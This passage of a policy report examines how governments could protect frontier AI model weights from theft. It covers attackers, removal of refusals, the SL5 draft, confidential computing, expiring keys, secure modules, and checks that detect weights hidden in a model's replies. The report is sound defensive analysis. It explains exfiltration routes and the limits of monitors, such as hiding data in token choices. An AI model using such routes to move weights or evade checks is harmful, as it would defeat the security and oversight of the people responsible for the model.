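| 16 | 5.6 terabytes | 6.7 terabytes | 3 | 11 |
| 8 | 2.8 terabytes | 3.4 terabytes | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | 1.4 terabytes | 1.7 terabytes | 1 | 3 |

Renting a single B300 server costs $40 an hour, or about $29,000 a month, assuming a rate of $5 per chip-hour. One server is enough for a small team to use the model all day, but serving the public would take many more. A user could also run the smallest version from a server's ordinary memory, which is cheaper but much slower.

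### States, criminal groups and individuals

An intelligence service has the engineers to remove refusals and can easily pay for a few servers, so stealing a version with refusals already removed saves it very little, perhaps a few days. It gains much more from the model itself, particularly if its own country's AI industry is weak, and from any secrets in the weights. It can also use a stolen model without the developer monitoring it, which matters to a service that would otherwise have to send its questions to an American company. Bengio and colleagues note that state-linked groups already use AI tools in their cyber operations, according to AI companies' own security analyses.

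A state is unlikely to make money by selling the public access to a stolen model. Banerjee argues that Russia, for example, lacks the chips to undercut OpenAI's prices. A state might sell a copy to another government, possibly for more than $100 million, though Banerjee has doubts about the resale value. He expects states to avoid publishing stolen weights, since the original developer could recognise its model and the diplomatic consequences would be serious.

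Missing refusals could make the most practical difference to criminal groups. A successful ransomware gang can afford $29,000 a month and may employ good programmers, but few gangs have people who have trained very large language models. With a helpful-only model, they wouldn't need to find such a person. But a gang like this can already run GLM-5.3 without stealing anything, or hijack a company's account, as the criminals behind the Fireworks break-ins apparently did. A stolen model has to be enough of an improvement on these options to justify the servers, the maintenance and the attention of the FBI. A lead of six or seven months might be enough for a gang that depends on finding new software flaws, but it wouldn't be for one that writes fraudulent emails.

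An individual is the least likely of the three to steal a model of this size, and can rarely afford to run one except for short periods on rented machines. Individuals are also the most likely to be stopped by a refusal, so the worst cases involve a more capable thief passing the model on. Activists who believe all AI should be open might publish the weights, or a criminal might sell access by the hour to buyers who need neither servers nor skill. A seller who started with an ordinary model would probably have removed its refusals first, since a model that refuses is hard to sell to criminals.

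## Protections for weights in government hands

A skilled thief can remove the refusals from an ordinary model, so the danger from a government's copy depends largely on how well the holder protects it. Agencies and contractors can tighten physical, network and personnel security. They can also use chips that keep the weights encrypted until the model runs, or leave the weights with the developer.

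### The SL5 draft standard

The most demanding published plan comes from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit effort of government specialists, data-centre operators and security staff from AI companies. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published version 0.1 of its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* in March 2026. They assume an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts whose knowledge is years ahead of the public state of the art. The attacker can use a state's infrastructure and spend years and up to $1 billion on the operation.

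The task force wants leading developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it in place within six months of deciding to. The draft therefore covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a page from the Institute for Security and Technology, adds that the group also plans a roadmap and working prototypes. The group's main concern is a company close to automating AI research. An agency that only runs a finished model has a simpler job, because it needs far less software near the weights.

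Under the draft, the whole network has an air gap, and the machines that read the weights sit in smaller isolated zones within it called weight enclaves. Each enclave stays within one facility. People elsewhere on the network send requests in and get answers back. Only software that has passed testing and carries a valid cryptographic signature may run inside, and nobody may write and run code there interactively. An agency team training a model to refuse less would have to develop its programs outside the enclave and submit them for approval, which is much less convenient than working on the CIA network that Joshua Schulte copied files from.

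A hardware device also limits how fast data can leave the enclave. This slows a theft even if nobody notices it, but it is practical only if the weights are much larger than the answers people need. Thiergart and colleagues do not specify an exact limit. At 100 kilobits per second, stealing a four-terabyte model would take about ten years, or one year if the thief compressed it tenfold. The same connection could carry text to roughly 60 people at once, assuming 4 bytes per token and 50 tokens per second for each person. To serve 6,000 people, the site would need a limit 100 times higher, and stealing the uncompressed model would then take 37 days. The limit therefore suits a small laboratory better than a department-wide service.

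A cap on network transfers doesn't stop someone from carrying out a drive. The draft permits larger transfers on encrypted drives, so it also needs rules for staff. Two authorised people must approve sensitive operations on the weights, and at least one of them must be vetted as a custodian, the highest of five levels. At least two authorised people must be in the secure rooms at all times. The organisation vets staff again every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest.

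Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a company's own background checks are enough against this attacker, and list this as an open question. Government sites can use security clearances, though these did not stop Schulte or Peter Williams. The two-person rule would have hindered Williams, who used a portable drive, more directly, but it fails if the second person is an accomplice or approves requests without checking them.

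### What a classified site would have to add

The draft builds on a catalogue of security controls from NIST and on the government's construction rules for rooms that hold its most sensitive intelligence. The task force plans to map its requirements to Impact Level 6 but has not yet done so. An existing classified site would need some additions to meet the requirements.

| Subject | Usual protection at a classified site | What the SL5 draft adds |
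|---|---|---|
| Outbound data | Rules and filters on what may leave | A hardware limit on how fast data can leave the enclave |
| Cables between buildings | Protected conduit for unencrypted traffic | Protected conduit for encrypted enclave traffic too |
| Radio emissions | Shielding for the room or building | Shielded racks around the machines that run the model |
| Software | A list of approved programs | A valid signature on every program, including those on the AI chips |
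| People | Clearances and a work-related need for access | A second authorised person for work on the weights |
| Chips | Checks on suppliers and equipment | Chips that can shut the surrounding server out of their memory |

A cleared contractor could also get NSA-certified encryption devices, which most private companies can't buy. A contractor's unclassified office would have to build nearly all its protections from scratch.

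RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) is closer to what an agency needs, since it covers facilities that only run trained models. Its design divides the system into strictly separated parts and connects them through data diodes, which let information pass in only one direction. Engineers would prove mathematically that the rules for exchanging data between the parts work as intended.

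Neither plan would disable an unencrypted copy that got past all these barriers.

### Weights that only the chip can read

Confidential computing is meant to stop an administrator from copying the weights out of a server's memory while the model runs. The weights stay encrypted until they reach the accelerator, the chip that runs the model.

1. The manufacturer builds a secret identity key into each chip.
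2. When the chip starts, it records which software it has loaded and signs the record with that key.
3. Whoever holds the decryption key for the weights checks the record, a step called attestation.
4. If the software is on the approved list, the key holder sends the decryption key in a form that only this chip can read.
5. The chip decrypts the weights and runs the model.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* says the method has two purposes, to keep both the model and users' data confidential. Pattern Labs, now called Irregular, points out that RAND strongly recommends the method for SL4 and SL5. Irregular sells security services to AI companies, and its chief executive co-wrote the RAND report, so the two endorsements are not independent.

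According to *AI Security Priorities*, confidential computing could let a developer run its model on a customer's servers and still keep control of the weights. An agency's administrators would be able to start and use the model but not read the weight file. This can work behind an air gap if a machine on the site checks the server's software, or if a courier carries a signed record of that software out and the decryption key back in. However, if the site's staff control the checking machine, they can approve software that copies the weights.

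Today's chips lack some of the features needed to protect weights. Thiergart and colleagues write that Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the server's main processor to isolate their memory and verify code, so an attacker who defeats the processor's protections may reach the weights. Chip makers also don't promise that their chips will resist physical attacks. Even with signed software, an intruder might combine approved operations to move data out in an unapproved way, and current products have no mechanism to prevent this. Chip makers have to build the missing features into the design, which takes years.

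*CloakLM* identifies two further problems with confidential computing. The weights remain unencrypted in the chip's own memory, behind access controls, so someone with the chip and the right equipment might read them. The technology also adds about 10–20% to response times, and most operators do without it.

The gap in physical protection matters more on a drone that an enemy may capture than in a guarded room. *Tessera* (2026) describes a way to stream encrypted weights to the accelerators in small devices at close to full speed. It does not cover attacks that recover secrets by measuring a chip's power use or electromagnetic emissions, although these are among the first methods a well-equipped laboratory would try on a captured device.

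### Keys that expire

A developer could issue a decryption key that the chip will use for only 30 days, and send a new one each month. If the developer decides that the agency should no longer have the model, it can stop sending keys, and the model will stop working within 30 days. By comparison, the Pentagon was still removing Claude after six months.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a similar arrangement for regulating AI chips. An authority would issue time-limited licences and revoke them by refusing to renew them. If a chip needed a licence for all its work, the authority could in effect switch it off remotely. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains that a licence could expire after a fixed time or a fixed amount of computation. A physical drive could carry the licence to an air-gapped chip, so the site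 would not need an internet connection.

Expiring keys would solve part of the problem of finding every copy. The developer would not have to locate a forgotten backup or a misplaced drive, because it would hold only encrypted weights. The same is true of a stolen server once its last key has expired. But expiry doesn't protect weights that someone extracted unencrypted while the key was valid, or an encrypted copy whose thief also obtained the key. The chip must also have a clock or counter that the site can't turn back.

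No site can buy chip-level controls today that would resist a state. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, licences added to current chips through their firmware, the basic software that controls them, are very unlikely to withstand state attackers. Security cameras and other ways of detecting tampering might help. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists hardware off-switches, remote disablement and hardware-enforced licences among the mechanisms that still need research. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) describes most enforcement mechanisms as policy proposals that nobody can yet build into a chip.

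*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) sketches a sturdier design, with thousands of varied security blocks spread across each chip so that disabling one isn't enough. Each authorisation requires about 10 kilobytes of data to leave the site, which may worry the operator of an air-gapped network. This is too little to threaten the weights, since a four-terabyte file would need 400 million such messages. But a single message could carry a typical 32-byte encryption key or several pages of secret text, so security staff would want to inspect every one.

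A military customer may refuse an expiring key even if the technology works. The developer could disable the model by withholding a renewal, a power the Pentagon feared Anthropic already had over Claude. A submarine or a besieged unit might also miss a renewal, and an enemy could try to stop the courier carrying the new key.

A longer licence makes a missed renewal less likely but lets a stolen machine work for longer. The government could instead hold the renewal keys at an office separate from the sites that run the model. The developer would lose its power to revoke, and a commander would no longer depend on the company's goodwill. A military would probably accept this form most readily, and it would preserve much of the protection against theft, because a lost server or backup would still eventually become useless. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* also discusses softening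 a licence requirement by always allowing a basic set of safe actions, so that an expired system would keep some functions.

Older chips limit what any such scheme can do. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that chips without attestation will remain in use for a long transition period. The agency can buy new hardware for its own sites, but a thief with unencrypted weights can run them on older chips.

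### Secure weight modules

A secure weight module would replace the general-purpose server with a sealed device that stores the weights and does all the model's computation. Users could send questions and get answers, but the hardware would have no command for copying the weights. *AI Security Priorities* compares it to the hardware security modules that already protect encryption keys. Those modules contain fairly simple circuits, while a weight module would need the equivalent of a full AI accelerator inside its tamper-resistant case.

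The module would suit an air-gapped customer because the device itself provides the protection, without a link to the developer. If the hardware let the model answer queries but blocked training, neither the agency nor a thief could train the refusals out of an ordinary model. Someone who stole a module holding a helpful-only model could still query it, unless the module also required a key that had to be renewed.

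Nobody can buy the complete module yet, and it is probably several years from production. Leading firms estimate that protection against tampering by a state will take 18 months to four years to develop. The module's designers aim to slow the model by less than 10%. They have no general defense against distillation.

### Checking replies for hidden data

In 2025, Rinberg and colleagues proposed a method for detecting weights hidden in a model's ordinary replies. A language model chooses each token partly at random, but the random numbers come from a starting value called a seed. A second machine with the same model, prompt and seed should therefore make almost the same choices. In the experiments, small rounding errors could legitimately change only about 2% of tokens. An intruder who wants to avoid detection has to hide data in those few choices.

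The team tested the method on 500 prompts from real chats, using four open-weight models with between 3 and 30 billion weights. For the largest model, the check limited stolen data to less than 0.5% of a reply's capacity, while wrongly flagging less than 1% of legitimate output. Checking takes fairly little computing time because the second machine reads a finished reply in one pass, which is typically three to ten times faster than writing it, and it can check a random sample instead of every reply.

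The method assumes that the intruder has not gained access to the checking machine or its logs, can't send information through timing or power use, and can't steal the hardware. It detects theft but doesn't prevent it unless the operator holds replies until they pass the check.

An air-gapped site would use the method at the edge of a weight enclave. With the 100-kilobit cap, a thief limited to 0.5% of the traffic would need about 2,000 years to move four terabytes, or 200 after tenfold compression. But the checking machine needs its own copy of the weights, and the site would have to guard both that copy and the complete logs of prompts and replies, which would also contain secrets. For models that handle images, Brown and colleagues suggest the cheaper measure of physically separating the servers that hold the weights from the ones that assemble the final output, so that only the language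 model's small output can leave the weight servers.

### Scrambling the weights in memory

*CloakLM* deals with an attacker who reads a chip's memory from outside the software that runs the model, perhaps from a neighbouring machine. Standard software stores the weights in long, orderly blocks, which makes the raw data easy to reassemble. CloakLM scatters the weights and can reshuffle them at intervals. It also adds dummy traffic to the connection between the chip and the server.

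The researchers rebuilt an 11-gigabyte portion of a Llama model from a memory dump in about eight hours without the defence, but could not rebuild even 64 megabytes in the same time with it. The dummy traffic slowed the copying of 48 gigabytes from 45 seconds to just over eight minutes, which is useful only if a guard or an alarm can respond that fast. The researchers lacked the special hardware for a second attack, which involves listening to the connection between chip and server, so they simulated it in software.

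The added delays were small. Loading took about 1.1 seconds longer per gigabyte, which at that rate would add about 18 minutes for a one-terabyte model. Each reshuffle took about 1.5 seconds per chip, and ordinary replies were no slower.

CloakLM needs no new hardware or outside connection, so a classified site could adopt it sooner than most alternatives. However, it depends on the server's operating system being secure and encrypts nothing, so an administrator like Schulte could read the map of where each piece is stored, or just copy the original file from the disk. CloakLM is more useful in a shared cloud, where strangers' machines are close by, than at a site whose main danger is its own staff.

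### Leaving the file with the developer

An agency doesn't have to hold the weights if the developer hosts the model. The developer can serve a loosened variant from its own machines, or serve its ordinary model and grant the agency added permissions. OpenAI's cloud-only terms with the Pentagon are an example of such hosting, though the company ruled out a helpful-only model. A cloud contract is not enough unless the developer also controls the machines or the decryption keys. Anthropic, for example, could not shut off the copies of Claude that the Pentagon and its providers ran.

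| Military need | Hosted loosened variant | Hosted ordinary model with a permission grant |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to violent or sensitive questions | Met, if the training removed the relevant refusals | Met only as far as the developer trained the model to relax them |
| Secret prompts | Met only on a cleared network | Met only on a cleared network |
| Work without a connection | Not met | Not met |
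| Assurance that the supplier can't shut it off | Not met | Not met |
| Further training on the agency's secret data | Possible if the developer has cleared staff and machines | Not met, because the weights stay the same |

The permission grant is safer where it works, because it leaves no weights with loosened refusals to steal, even from the developer. It is probably enough for an analyst at headquarters who needs summaries of classified reports. An officer who plans strikes may face refusals that no permission lifts. A hosted variant with loosened refusals would serve that officer without giving the agency a copy of the weights.

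A ship that has lost its satellite link needs a local model. If the crew can accept a weaker model than the developer's best, the ship could carry an open-weight model edited to refuse fewer requests, such as EdgeRunner AI's. Unless the agency had also trained it on secret material, an enemy who captured the model would gain little, because anyone can download the original and try the same edit.

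Some offices at a nuclear weapons laboratory or an intelligence agency may be unable to accept any of these compromises, because they need a leading model that runs on a closed network and that no supplier can interrupt. Their realistic option today is to keep the weights at a single well-guarded site, with a cap on outbound data and a two-person rule, and to add better chips when they exist.

### What a government can do after a theft

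If a thief took an encrypted file, the holder should first find out whether the thief also took the key, because the file may be harmless without it.

Tracing stolen weights is harder because an investigator has to examine the weights themselves to read the watermark that Brown and colleagues designed. That is possible if the thief publishes the weights or the police seize a computer that holds them, but not if a foreign intelligence service keeps them on its own servers.

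Whoever lost the file should also warn the other sites that hold the same model, because the thief may have got in through a contractor or software flaw that the sites share. *AI Security Priorities* finds that model theft falls largely outside existing incident response plans. It proposes rehearsing the response to a theft and writing playbooks that settle in advance who has the authority to disconnect a system. The experts surveyed ranked better sharing of information about threats and incidents as the second most important priority. An agency may resist warning others because this would reveal a classified loss and alert the thief that someone had noticed.

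Warnings allow others to protect likely targets. The developer still has the model and can use it to search widely used software for the flaws a thief would find, then report them to the software's makers. Like screening DNA orders, this reduces the harm from only one kind of misuse.

Neither these measures nor the standard responses to other AI incidents, such as cancelling accounts or going back to an earlier version of the model, can retrieve a stolen copy of the weights. If the police recover a drive, they can't prove that nobody copied it first. The experts' top priority is a national strategy to deter theft by other states. Its threats would have to work before the theft, because a government that gave in to pressure afterwards could hand back the weights and keep a copy.
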